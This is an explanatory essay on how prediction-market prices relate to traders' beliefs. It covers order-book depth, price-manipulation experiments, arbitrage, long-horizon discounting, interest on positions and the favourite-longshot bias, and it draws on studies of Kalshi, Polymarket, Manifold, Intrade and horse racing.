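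A larger b makes the price harder to move but increases the sponsor's possible loss. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes b as a subsidy that buys deeper liquidity at a known maximum cost. If the price opens at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b × ln 2, which is $69 when b is $100 and $6,931 when it is $10,000. When b is $10,000, a $25 purchase would raise a 10-cent price only to about 10.2 cents. If few people trade, such a price mostly reflects the sponsor's choice of opening quote. Once a market has enough traders, they can supply the offers themselves. Polymarket, for example, began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book.

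The cost of moving a price depends on the order book's depth, meaning how much people are offering to trade at each price. In the inflation market, sellers were offering 105 contracts at 32 cents and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Raising the best ask by one cent would therefore have cost $33.60, and raising it by two cents would have cost about a hundred times as much. Buyers were offering only $16.80 at 28 cents.

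The amount available at the best price can be a poor guide to depth. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, analysed a sample of 600 Polymarket markets and found that the best price typically held only about 14% of the amount available at the ten best prices. The bid-ask spread was usually about 4% of the price for contracts near 50 cents, but 13 to 18% for contracts under 10 cents. In the median market, the offers that people accepted were as concentrated as if 32 accounts had supplied equal amounts. In the most concentrated market, the equivalent number was two or three.

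### What happened when researchers pushed prices

Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on 817 Manifold markets shows how long a price change can last when no information prompted it. They placed their bets between December 2023 and April 2024, only in markets with at least 10 traders. Moving a price 5 points up or down cost at most 200 mana, then worth about $2 as a charitable donation.

Rasooly and Rozzi placed $2 bets to push prices up in some markets and down in others. They chose the direction at random, so the bets contained no information about the events. The bets created a 10-point gap between the two groups' average prices. The gap shrank to about 7.5 points in the first week but was still 6.9 points after 30 days. More than half the effect remained after two months.

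The push's effect on the price faded more in busier markets. Where someone had traded in the 24 hours before the push, 51% of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 19% where no one had. In the quarter of markets with the most traders, 37% disappeared. Other differences between busy and quiet markets could explain part of this.

The main experiment used play money, but Rasooly and Rozzi got a similar result in a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets where the currency could be converted into dollars. They moved prices by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. The gap shrank over the next six days, perhaps faster than in the main experiment, but it didn't disappear.

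These small pushes left the price looking plausible. A jump from 10 to 60 cents would probably attract more attention. Earlier research had found that such effects were short-lived. In Colin Camerer's 1998 experiment at racetracks, the effect of random bets vanished within about 20 minutes, but he cancelled the bets after about 12. Races also end far sooner than most Manifold markets. Rasooly and Rozzi left out markets due to resolve after 2025, which they thought might be relatively easy to manipulate.

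In their simulations, traders who agreed with one another reversed more of a push to the price than traders who disagreed. But inferring disagreement from a push that lasts is risky, because a push can also last when there are few traders, when they have learned from the new price, or when they never come back to look at it.

### When prices don't add up

Traders can correct some pricing errors without having an opinion about the event. If exactly one of five candidates will win and their YES contracts cost 90 cents in total, a trader can buy one of each and be sure of receiving $1. This is called arbitrage. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, looked for it in Polymarket markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. They found apparent opportunities in 662 of 1,578 markets with several outcomes. In 7,051 of about 17,200 cases, the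 YES and NO prices of the same contract failed to add up to $1 at some point. They estimate that traders made about $40 million from such gaps.

The study probably overstates how often a sure profit was available. When nobody had traded a contract recently, Saguillo and colleagues used its last price for up to two and a half hours, then counted its price as zero. Either step can make prices seem not to add up when they are merely old. Polymarket also automatically matches people selling YES and NO for a combined $1, so someone who bought both sides of the same contract for less would normally have had to buy them at different times. The researchers count purchases up to about an hour apart as a single opportunity, but acknowledge that the price can move against the trader in between. Some of the $40 million was therefore a reward for taking risks.

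Pricing mistakes that traders can find with arithmetic alone are the easiest to correct. If they can last long enough for people to earn millions from them, a poor estimate of the chance of a war can probably last longer, because correcting it requires knowledge of the subject and a willingness to risk losing money.

### Kalshi's COVID markets

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus writes that Kalshi opened in July 2021 with regular weekly questions about COVID cases and vaccinations, as experts had recommended. Trading averaged $8,000 per market, which the writer considers too little to be credible. One contract was on whether Germany's cases would exceed 35,000 for the week ending 28 December 2021. Its price was 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved YES.

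That miss proves little by itself, since events with a 3% chance do sometimes happen and traders could hardly have priced in a variant they didn't know about. The $8,000 volume was also close to the median for the Kalshi contracts that Bürgi and colleagues studied. But such low volume makes it hard to tell what the 3% meant. It could have come from many people who had studied the epidemic and were confident, or from a handful who hadn't thought about it much. An epidemiologist who put the chance at 20% might have been able to buy only a few dollars' worth before the price rose.

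### When is a mistake worth correcting?

Defenders of prediction markets reply that a wrong price attracts people who can profit by correcting it. In the simulations in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a large biased trader distorted the price only temporarily, and needed about 40% of all the money in the market to cause a meaningful error. The exact share depends on the simulation's settings. But in a small market where traders have $8,000 between them, 40% is only $3,200.

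The reply also holds only if the profit is large enough to be worth someone's time. Suppose a trader in the inflation market has good evidence that the chance is 40%. Buying all 105 contracts offered at 32 cents has an expected profit of $6.80 after fees, which wouldn't pay for an hour of research. Buying everything offered at 33 cents would add about $550 in expected profit, but the trader would have to risk more than $3,300 with a 60% chance of losing it all. The trader also has to be confident that the people on the other side of the trade don't have better information.

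Bürgi and colleagues found that makers on Kalshi who bought contracts costing 50 cents or more earned an average return of 2.6%, often within days. Traders had apparently left this pattern uncorrected, and the researchers suggest that there was too little money on offer, that the bets were too risky, or that nobody had noticed. The standard deviation of returns on a single contract was 33%, but someone who divided their money equally among 100 unrelated contracts would reduce it to about 3%, so the small amounts on offer seem a better explanation than risk.

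### What to look up beside the price

Several other figures help to interpret a price, though none directly measures the spread of beliefs. One is the number of open positions, which are the pairs of YES and NO contracts that people currently hold.

| Figure | What it indicates | What it leaves open about disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best bid and best ask | The prices at which someone can trade now | A wide gap may only mean that few people have posted offers, and a narrow gap is possible even if beliefs are far apart |
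| Depth | How much money it would take to move the price | One rich trader or one program may have posted most of the offers |
| Recent volume | Whether people have traded at around this price lately | A few people may be trading the same contracts back and forth |
| Open positions | How much people still have at stake on each side | A large number may reflect strong disagreement, wealthy traders or people buying insurance |

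Open positions are probably the most useful of these for judging disagreement, because someone must hold each side. But having hardly any open positions could mean either that the traders agree or that almost nobody has looked at the market.

Accounts can inflate a market's volume by trading with themselves or by quickly reversing a trade with the same partner. Dubach found that such trades made up about 1% of the total in the median market and 22% in the worst, though the method would miss more elaborate schemes. High volume also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Asterisk essay reports that Kalshi and Polymarket markets with more trading were more accurate if they lasted at least 90 days, but found no significant relationship for shorter ones.

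Describing the inflation contract as "a 28% chance" leaves out most of what a reader needs. It would be more informative to report that people could sell YES at 28 cents or buy it at 32, with about $50 on offer at those two prices.

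## What does a distant resolution date do to the price?

A bet on next week's inflation figure ties up money for a few days, but a bet on an event in 2030 can tie it up for four years. If the exchange pays no interest on stakes, bettors lose the interest they could have earned in a bank, so people whose beliefs are fairly close to the price have no reason to bet.

### Who stays out

Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, added a waiting time to Manski's market. Suppose a risk-neutral trader can earn r a year elsewhere and will hold any contract until it resolves in T years. Buying YES for p dollars means giving up p(1 + r)^T dollars at the end. The contract pays q dollars on average, so it is worth buying only if:

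q > p(1 + r)^T

A NO contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average, so it is worth buying only if 1 − q is greater than (1 − p)(1 + r)^T. Rearranging gives:

q < 1 − (1 − p)(1 + r)^T

Anyone whose belief lies between these limits does not trade. If r is 4% and T is four years, (1 + r)^T is about 1.17, which gives the following limits.

| Price of YES | Who buys NO | Who buys YES |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | Nobody | Those who believe more than 11.7% |
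| 45 cents | Those who believe less than 35.7% | Those who believe more than 52.6% |
| 80 cents | Those who believe less than 76.6% | Those who believe more than 93.6% |
| 90 cents | Those who believe less than 88.3% | Nobody |

The range of beliefs at which traders abstain is (1 + r)^T − 1 wide, or 17 percentage points here, unless it is cut off at 0 or 100%. It extends further on the side of the more expensive contract, because buying that contract ties up more money. Nobody buys YES above about 85 cents, since even a certain dollar in four years is worth only 85 cents today. For the same reason, nobody buys NO when YES costs less than about 15 cents.

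A long wait for resolution sets a minimum spread of beliefs, but only among people who bet. If a four-year contract trades at 45 cents and both sides intend to hold it, every YES buyer's belief is at least 17 percentage points above every NO buyer's. In Manski's original market, the price set no minimum, because traders could almost all agree at any price. Even with a long wait, the people who stay out may be far more numerous than those who bet and agree closely with each other.

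### How abstention moves the price

The price still equals the share of the money bet that is on YES, but a distant resolution date keeps some traders from betting. Whether this changes the price depends on who drops out. In the earlier crowd, whose beliefs range evenly from 50% to 100%, the price was 66.7 cents. With a four-year wait, everyone between about 61% and 78% drops out. That removes a third of the would-be buyers of YES and a third of the would-be buyers of NO, so the price stays at 66.7 cents.

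A lopsided crowd gives a different result. Suppose 90 traders believe an event has a 2% chance, 10 believe it has a 30% chance, and each has $100. Without a wait, the price in Manski's market is 10 cents. With a four-year wait, the 90 doubters won't buy NO until YES costs at least 16.2 cents. The price rises to that level even though the traders' beliefs haven't changed and still average 4.8%.

Antweiler's *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (2012) explains the same pull towards 50 cents by comparing how much money each side puts at risk. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. If YES costs 18 cents, a YES buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, a return of 11%. If YES costs 22 cents, a NO buyer pays 78 cents and expects to make 2, a return of 2.6%. Over two years, a bank account paying 4% a year returns about 8%. Only the YES trade beats the bank, so traders have a reason to correct the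 low price but not the high one, and unlikely events tend to stay overpriced. Likely events tend to stay underpriced for the same reason, with YES and NO reversed.

### Selling before the end

Real traders can sell a contract before it resolves. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 50% chance, which isn't enough to justify holding a 45-cent contract for four years. If the trader expects a report in six months to raise the price to 50 cents, buying now makes sense, because the contract needs to sell for only 45.9 cents then to match six months of bank interest.

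Resale therefore brings some abstainers back, but their purchases are weaker evidence of their beliefs. A trader who gives the event only a 30% chance might also buy at 45 cents, expecting others to become more optimistic by the summer. If enough people trade this way, the gap between the two sides can be smaller than 17 points.

Being able to resell early doesn't by itself remove the 85-cent ceiling. If everyone is certain of an event and wants 4% a year, a YES contract is worth 85.5 cents with four years left and 88.9 cents with three years left. Someone who buys it and sells a year later earns 4%, the same annual return as someone who holds it to resolution. Paying more makes sense only if the trader expects to resell to someone who will accept a lower return. In a thin market, the trader may also have to sell at a best bid several cents below the displayed price.

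### What happened on Intrade

Page and Clemen tested their theory on data from the Intrade exchange. They used about 513,000 transactions in 1,787 markets, which opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted 205 days on average. They sampled only ten transactions from each group of related markets to keep a few popular markets from dominating the results.

Events priced at 20 cents happened about 15% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents about 87% of the time. In political markets, the figures were 11% and 93%. The errors were larger when contracts had more than 100 days left, in both political and non-political markets.

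The errors are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are too large for lost bank interest to explain. At 4% a year, a 205-day wait produces an abstention range only about 2 points wide, whereas the overall errors were 5 to 7 points. Page and Clemen suggest that traders wanted a much higher return. Skilled traders could use the money for other profitable bets, and people who enjoy gambling don't want to leave it in one bet for months. The favourite-longshot bias also has causes unrelated to waiting, which may account for part of the gap.

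A rule for profiting from the errors, learned from the earlier half of the markets, was to buy when the price was above 50 cents and sell when it was below. It earned an average of 9.55% in the later half. That gain would have disappeared for a trader who wanted 25% a year, so the prices could be poor forecasts without offering such a trader any profit.

Two observations don't fit the simple model well. People traded at prices above 95 cents and below 5 cents with a year or more to go, when under the model one side of the market should have no traders. Page and Clemen suspect that some of these traders enjoyed the bet or wanted to influence the price. The bias also persisted even though Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000.

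Page and Clemen conclude that markets on events a year or more away will produce either no price or a biased one. That is plausible but goes beyond most of their data, since their longest market lasted only 649 days.

### Betting on the return of Jesus

Polymarket offered a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) reports that NO cost about 96 cents for months. Polymarket usually treats prices as probabilities, which would put the chance of his return at about 4%.

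Someone who was certain that Jesus would not return could make about 4.2% by buying NO and waiting for most of a year. Under the formula, a trader who wanted 4% a year would buy NO at 96 cents with a full year left only if they put the chance of his return below 0.16%. A trader who put it between 0.16% and 4.16% would not trade. A reader therefore can't tell from the price whether traders put the chance at one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

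Contracts on election candidates with almost no chance of winning can end up with similar prices. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* recalls that contracts on Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Hillary Clinton could cost 4 or 5 cents early in the 2024 race. Betting against them would have earned at most 4 or 5% over a year, about what a savings account paid with less risk.

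This explains why people didn't push the price lower, but not why anyone bought YES contracts. Some buyers may have been joking, and others may have sincerely believed that Jesus would return. A trader who was certain he would not could also have had a financial reason to buy.

Suppose every trader is certain that the Jesus contract will resolve NO and wants a return of 4% a year. With a year left, NO costs 96.2 cents and YES costs 3.8. If nothing changes, YES will fall to 1.9 cents after six months. But if an election is approaching by then, and traders want their cash back to bet on it, they might require 12% a year to leave money in the contract. NO would then cost 94.5 cents and YES would cost 5.5. Someone who bought YES at the start could sell it for a gain of 43%, if they sold before the price fell towards zero at the end of the year.

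That trader has bet on the future value of cash on Polymarket. The contract's price can rise because cash there has become scarcer, even if nobody thinks the event has become more likely. The same applies to any cheap contract with a distant resolution date, so a rise from 3 cents to 5 is weak evidence that traders' beliefs have changed.

### How much of the error comes from waiting?

Gebele and Matthes tried to measure the return that Polymarket traders require. They collected markets listed up to the end of 2025 in which one side had cost at least 90 cents for seven days in a row. They looked at the highest prices at each distance from settlement, assuming hardly anyone doubted that these contracts would pay out. The gap between those prices and $1 would then be mostly compensation for waiting. The average implied return was 3.1%, 4.4% or 6.9% a year, depending on how strictly they defined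 "highest".

They then checked how often the near-certain side had won. Before any adjustment, the gap between results and prices grew by about 1.7 percentage points for every 100 days left until resolution. Adjusting prices for the cost of waiting reduced this slope by 48% at the lowest implied return and 88% at the highest. When they estimated the adjustment from one set of events and applied it to others, the reduction was 56 to 93%.

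This is good evidence that waiting lowers the price of near-certain contracts, but the percentages depend on separating the effect of waiting from the effect of doubt. A contract due to settle in a year may cost 95 cents because traders want a return, because they see a small chance of losing, or both. If doubt grows with the time to settlement, it lowers even the highest prices, and the adjustment treats that effect as part of the effect of waiting. Testing the adjustment on other events doesn't solve this problem, since doubt affects those prices too. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt makes their estimated returns too high.

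They also left out markets that later reversed sharply. This helps find contracts that were nearly certain, but it discards many of the cases where traders were right to be doubtful. Long-running contracts have more time to reverse, so the exclusion may exaggerate the pattern they set out to explain.

The adjustment helped less across a wider set of prices, reducing the average squared gap between prices and frequencies by only 20% for contracts with more than 180 days left. It also can't be applied to both sides of a contract in the middle of the range. For a four-year contract at 45 cents, dividing by 0.855 turns the YES price into 52.6% and the 55-cent NO price into 64.3%, which add up to 117%. These figures correspond to the two ends of the abstention range, since YES buyers put the event's probability above 52.6% and NO buyers put it below 35.7%.

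More convincing evidence comes from a feature that returns some of the traders' money early. In some Polymarket events with several candidates, a trader can exchange NO contracts on different candidates for cash and YES contracts on the rest. With three candidates, NO on A and NO on B together pay $1 whoever wins, plus another $1 if C wins. The trader can therefore exchange them for $1 now and a YES contract on C.

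With eight candidates, a trader holding NO on seven hopeless ones can get $6 back at once and wait only for the last dollar. If a guaranteed dollar at settlement is worth 96 cents today, the seven NO contracts should cost about 99.4 cents each, and each YES about 0.6 cents instead of 4. Gebele and Matthes found that near-certain contracts in such events cost closer to $1, and closer still when there were more candidates. A hopeless candidate on a long list can therefore be cheaper than the Jesus contract even if traders consider both equally impossible.

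### A simulation with AI traders

Gebele and Matthes couldn't observe the true probability of any event. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, simulated 400 markets with the true probability set at 5% or 95%. Each market had ten traders run by GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model. Half the traders had instructions to be highly tolerant of risk, and the other half to be moderately tolerant. Each trader started with $10,000 and saw the results of 200 random draws made with the true probability.

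The AI traders' instructions said the event would resolve in either four days or two years. After ten rounds of trading, the traders could put their remaining cash into a safe asset paying 4% a year or a risky one averaging 10%. In half the markets, their contracts also earned 4% a year.

Without interest, the average error in the final price rose by 0.72 percentage points, from about 2.0 in the four-day markets to 2.8 in the two-year ones. Maresca had extended Antweiler's model to these conditions and expected an error of about 6 points. Using the midpoint between the best bid and ask as the final price, instead of the last trade, reduced the increase to 0.40 points, which was not statistically significant.

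The longer wait had a much larger effect on how much the AI traders bet. At the end of trading, they held 75% of their wealth in contracts in the four-day markets and 17% in the two-year markets. Interest raised the two-year share to 62% and removed about 83% of the increase in the pricing error.

The error would probably have been larger if the traders had compared each bet with the interest from a bank account. A risk-neutral trader who puts the probability at 5% and plans to wait two years should refuse to buy NO until YES costs about 12 cents. Some of the AI traders may have ignored the interest, or they may have planned to sell in a later round, which required no waiting because the simulated two years began only after the tenth round. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about real markets in which people trade throughout the wait.

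Maresca suggests that earlier studies exaggerated the bias by comparing distant events with nearer ones that people knew more about. That comparison is a problem, but ignorance alone doesn't explain what Page and Clemen found. Traders who know little can still set prices that match how often events happen, by keeping those prices closer to the average for such events. Maresca also describes Page and Clemen's errors as 4.7 to 10.9 points for contracts with more than 100 days left. But Page and Clemen give errors of 4.7 and 7.4 points for prices of 20 and 80 cents, and those figures cover contracts at all distances from resolution.

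The two 2026 studies have nearly opposite weaknesses. Maresca knew the true probability and could vary the waiting time alone, but the traders were copies of one model, had no money of their own, and only read about the two-year wait in a prompt. Their beliefs were also unusually close because they all saw similar evidence. Gebele and Matthes studied people who really waited for their money, but had to infer how much of each price reflected doubt.

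For near-certain contracts on a real exchange, Gebele and Matthes are a better guide than Maresca. If traders require a return of 3 to 7% a year, a contract certain to pay $1 in a year will trade about 3 to 7 cents below $1. That is several times the effect Maresca finds over two years. Maresca's most useful finding is that participation can collapse while the price hardly moves, so a price on a distant event may look accurate even when traders have staked very little money on it.

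### Who pays interest now?

Antweiler proposed that exchanges invest traders' deposits and pass on the returns, and Kalshi now does something similar. Kalshi's *Great deal. Bad graphic design* announced interest of 4.05% a year on cash and open positions, starting on 10 October 2024. By December 2026 the rate was 3.50%, according to Kalshi, and applied to positions in all of its prediction markets. To qualify, a user must be in the United States or its territories and have an average monthly balance, including positions, of at least $250.

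Polymarket began paying interest in September 2025 on a much shorter list of contracts. In March 2026, it was paying 4% a year on 13 events, none of them about AI. They included the 2028 US presidential election, the 2026 congressional elections, a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, and whether certain national leaders would leave office before 2027.

Interest paid by the exchange narrows the range of beliefs at which a trader abstains, because only the difference between that rate and the return available elsewhere matters. If the trader puts the interest back into the same contract and its price doesn't change, (1 + r)^T becomes ((1 + r)/(1 + i))^T, where r is the return available elsewhere and i is the exchange's rate. At Kalshi's rate, a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere has a four-year range about 2 points wide instead of 17. For someone who expects 10% a year from shares, the range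 is still 28 points wide. With the contract at 45 cents, that person would buy YES only if they thought the probability was above 57%, and NO only if they thought it was below 30%.

Both exchanges calculate interest on the current value of a position, not on what the trader paid. In Maresca's example, someone buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and the price immediately falls to 25 cents. The trader has spent $500 but now earns interest on $250. Both exchanges can also change their rates, so a trader who buys a four-year contract can't count on today's rate for all four years.

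Paying interest on only some contracts may make the others less attractive. A Polymarket user can hold both YES and NO on an eligible event and collect 4% whatever the outcome. Gebele and Matthes point out that this could raise the return people demand from contracts that pay no interest, although they don't yet see clear signs of it.

Other obstacles remain even when traders earn a high rate of interest. In Maresca's two-year markets, the gap between the best bid and ask was 2.3 cents with interest, compared with 1.1 cents in the four-day markets. Traders must also trust the exchange to survive and to apply the resolution rule fairly several years from now. And interest can't make up for a payout that arrives when money is worthless, as it might be after a catastrophe.

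## Does good calibration show what traders believe?

Anyone can check prices against outcomes, however the prices came about. They collect many contracts that traded at about 20 cents, wait for them to resolve, and count how many paid out. If about 20% did, and the match is equally close at other prices, the prices are well calibrated.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In data from Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), 24% of Kalshi's weather contracts resolved YES. A forecaster who gave every one of them a 24% chance would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell which were more likely to resolve YES. A market can also forecast well overall and still be badly calibrated for very cheap or very expensive contracts, as *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out.

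### How many contracts does a test need?

Suppose 100 unrelated contracts trade at 5 cents and each has a 5% chance of paying out. Usually between one and nine of them will pay out, which is also quite likely if the true chance is 3%. Measuring the frequency to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 contracts.

The contracts also need to be unrelated. Thousands of trades on one election all depend on the same result, so Kalshi's good score in 2024 was weak evidence. Le studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. In the Kalshi data, allowing for the dependence between trades on the same event made the margins of error about 50 times as wide as treating every trade as independent. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, so this is like having one independent observation for every 2,500 trades.

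### The same record from two crowds

Suppose 1,000 contracts trade at 20 cents and 200 of them pay out, so the price is perfectly calibrated. Traders would produce this record if they all gave each event a 20% chance. They would also produce it if half always said 2% and half always said 38%, provided they had equal wealth and log utility.

Nobody in the divided crowd is well calibrated. One half gives each event a 2% chance, but the events happen ten times as often as that. The other half expects almost twice as many events as occur. Their errors cancel in the price. A united crowd can also be badly calibrated, for example if everyone says 20% and the events happen 30% of the time.

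Calibration compares prices with events, without using traders' beliefs. Even if we knew that each price equalled the traders' mean belief, we could conclude from good calibration only that the mean was about right.

### How disagreement can make longshots too expensive

Poor calibration can sometimes say more about disagreement. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, traders' beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 20%, and everyone stakes a whole budget. The traders are right on average. The share of them whose belief is above p is (0.20 − p)/0.20, and in Manski's market this share equals the price:

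(0.20 − p)/0.20 = p, so p = 1/6, or about 16.7 cents

At that price, someone who buys YES loses 40% on average. If the true chance is instead 90% and beliefs are spread evenly from 80% to 100%, the price is 83.3 cents, which is too low. In these examples, disagreement alone produces a favourite-longshot bias, with longshots overpriced and favourites underpriced.

For beliefs spread evenly over a range from m − h to m + h, the price is (m + h)/(1 + 2h). A wider range therefore gives a larger bias:

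| Traders' beliefs | Price of an event with a 10% chance |
|---|---|
| All 10% | 10 cents |
| 8% to 12% | 11.5 cents |
| 5% to 15% | 13.6 cents |
| 0% to 20% | 16.7 cents |

Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Aggregation of Information and Beliefs* (2009), an earlier version of their work on news, showed that this bias and the price's weak reaction to news can have the same cause.

When an event is very unlikely, very little disagreement is enough to make YES overpriced. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial (2012), in *Does Belief Heterogeneity Explain Asset Prices*, give an example with 100 traders with equal budgets and an event whose true chance is 0.9%. Ninety-nine traders know this, and one thinks the chance is slightly better than 1%. That trader puts 1% of the money on YES, so the price is 1 cent and the average return on YES is −10%. More generally, if some minimum share of the money always backs a longshot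 when it is fairly priced, the longshot becomes overpriced once its true chance is below that share.

These results depend on how traders bet. With log utility, the price in every row of the table would be 10 cents, and traders more cautious than that would produce the opposite bias.

### What happened on Kalshi

Bürgi and colleagues looked for this bias in Kalshi's records. They used 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts, counting YES and NO prices separately. All the prices came from the last ten days before trading closed, and about two-thirds were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more.

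Events with higher prices happened more often, and prices became more accurate as closing approached. But on average, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money after fees, while those who paid more than 50 cents made small profits. A small pricing error can cause a large percentage loss on a low-priced contract. If a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time, its price is off by only two points, but its buyers lose 40% before fees. Buyers of the opposite contract at 95 cents earn about 2%.

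The bias appeared in both lightly and heavily traded markets. People who posted offers lost an average of 9.6% per contract, and those who accepted offers lost 31.5%.

To explain these returns, Bürgi and colleagues used the model behind their 11-point estimate of disagreement. In that model, traders' beliefs form a bell curve whose mean lies 9% of the way from the true chance to 50%. The model reproduced the returns well, and the researchers describe both the disagreement and the overstatement of small chances as modest. The overstatement is modest in percentage points, but it turns a true chance of 5% into a mean belief of 9%, and a true chance of 1% into 5.4%.

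The data give a better estimate of the overstatement than of the disagreement. Among the best-fitting versions of the model, the overstatement stayed between 6 and 12% of the way to 50%. Without any overstatement, the model predicted that people who posted offers for cheap contracts would make money, but they lost money.

Bürgi and colleagues conclude that disagreement without biased beliefs can't explain the returns, but this depends on their assumption that every trader buys the same number of contracts. If half the traders buy one YES contract each and half buy one NO, the price is roughly the median belief, however widely beliefs differ. The crowd with beliefs from 0 to 20% would then produce a price of 10 cents instead of 16.7. If traders instead tend to spend a similar amount whatever the price, disagreement could account for some of what Bürgi and colleagues attribute to misjudgement.

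The bell curve also fits cheap contracts poorly. For an event with a 5% chance, it implies that about a fifth of traders put the chance below zero. Bürgi and colleagues say these impossible beliefs have little effect on their results, because those traders would buy NO anyway. But it is hard to treat 11 points as a measurement of how much traders disagree about unlikely events.

### Polymarket's longshots

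Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had held the contract until it resolved. The average return on longshots depends on the averaging method.

| What counts equally | Contracts under 10 cents | Contracts at 90 cents or more |
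|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Each dollar | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +0.4% |

Longshots did worse in events with many contracts, and these events get more weight when every contract counts equally. Longshots also did worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money. The dollar-weighted figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −47% to +8%.

Returns and calibration can even indicate opposite biases. When each contract counts equally, longshots lost 6.3% on average, yet they won 0.24 percentage points more often than their prices implied. If 1-cent contracts never win, their prices are off by only one percentage point, but their buyers lose everything. The cheapest contracts therefore affect average returns much more than average calibration errors.

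The pattern also differs by subject. Political longshots lost 16% on average when each contract counted equally and 46% when each dollar did. Sports longshots gained on both measures, though neither gain was clearly different from zero. Inferring disagreement from these averages would give a different answer for each subject and each way of averaging.

### Why political prices are too close to 50 cents

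Le measured calibration by fitting a line to log-odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

Perfect calibration means that a is 0 and b is 1. If a is 0 and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents. For Kalshi's political contracts with between two days and a month left, b was 1.83. If a is 0, one of these contracts priced at 70 cents has about an 83% chance of paying. Political prices were also too close to 50 cents on Polymarket, where b averaged 1.45. Kalshi's weather prices in the last two days were too far from 50 cents, with b between 0.69 and 0.97.

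Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker favourite-longshot pattern in politics than in most other Kalshi categories. This contradicts Le's result less than it seems to, because the two studies sampled prices differently. Bürgi and colleagues used at most one price per contract per day, all from the last ten days. Le included trades made months ahead and used every trade between 5 and 95 cents, which gives heavily traded races more weight.

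Le suggests that strong, opposing convictions may keep political prices near the middle, but acknowledges that the data can't separate this from other causes. Even if Le were right, the gap between the price and the true chance in Manski's market wouldn't determine the shape of the disagreement. Suppose the true chance is 83%, traders are right on average, and the price is 70 cents. An even spread of beliefs around 83% can't explain this, because the widest one possible, from 66 to 100%, gives a price of about 75 cents. A lopsided spread can, such as one in which 70% of traders believe the chance is 97% and the rest believe it is 50%.

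### Estimating typical disagreement

Researchers can estimate how much traders typically disagree if they have data from enough similar markets. Gandhi and Serrano-Padial used 176,652 horse races run in North America from 2003 to 2006. An average bet returned 76 cents on the dollar, but bets on the least favoured 1% of horses returned about 35 cents. They assumed that bettors were risk-neutral and that their errors were not systematically biased, then looked for the distribution of beliefs that best explained the odds and the winners.

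In the best-fitting model, about 70% of bettors had almost exactly correct beliefs, and the other 30% had widely scattered ones, with a typical error of nearly a factor of two. Only about 5% of bettors would prefer an extreme longshot to a horse picked at random, but their money is enough to make longshots far too expensive.

This works because the races can be used to measure how often horses at given odds win, and so how far the odds are from the true chances. A single market has only one price and one result. If the true chance is 10%, a contract priced at 16.7 cents is only 1.08 times as likely to pay nothing as it would be if the true chance were 16.7%. A contract that pays nothing is therefore almost no evidence that the price was too high, let alone that disagreement was the reason. An estimate for the average race also doesn't apply to any particular race, whose bettors may have been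 unusually united or divided.

### Other causes of the same bias

Even across many markets, the bias has several possible explanations. In each of these crowds, an event with a true chance of 10% trades at 16.7 cents:

| How traders bet | What they believe | Spread of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| They stake everything | Evenly spread from 0 to 20% | Wide |
| They have log utility | All 16.7% | None |
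| They have log utility | Half 1%, half 32.4% | Very wide |
| They enjoy long odds | All 10% | None |

The traders who enjoy long odds know the true chance. Those who buy YES accept an average loss of 40% for a small chance of multiplying their stake by six.

In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) tried to determine whether the bias comes from a taste for risk or from misjudged probabilities. They used bets on both single winners and combinations of horses, because the right explanation should account for the prices of both. Misjudged probabilities explained the prices better than a taste for risk did.

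Gandhi and Serrano-Padial compared taste for risk and misjudgement with a third explanation, disagreement among bettors, which fitted their data best. They also found that the bias was much stronger in maiden races, where none of the horses has won before and bettors have less to go on. A taste for risk shouldn't change between two races at the same track on the same day, but beliefs may well differ more when information is scarce. This is good evidence against a pure taste for risk but weaker evidence against misjudgement, because people may also overrate longshots more when they know less about them.

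Fees make returns harder to compare. Kalshi's fee for accepting an offer was about 7% of the price of a 5-cent contract but less than 0.4% of the price of a 95-cent one. Still, cheap Kalshi contracts lost money even before fees, and Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on longshots in Polymarket markets that charged no fees. A long wait for resolution can also push prices towards 50 cents, even if beliefs don't change.

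### From football matches to questions decades away

A good record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Le's model predicted calibration fairly well for combinations of subject, time left and trade size that were not in the data used to fit it, as long as those data included the same subject in other combinations. When Le left out a whole subject, the predictions were poor.

Calibration can change while a contract is trading. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) examined 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Hockey prices were almost perfectly calibrated between four hours and half an hour before trading closed, but in the last ten minutes, hockey contracts trading at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out.

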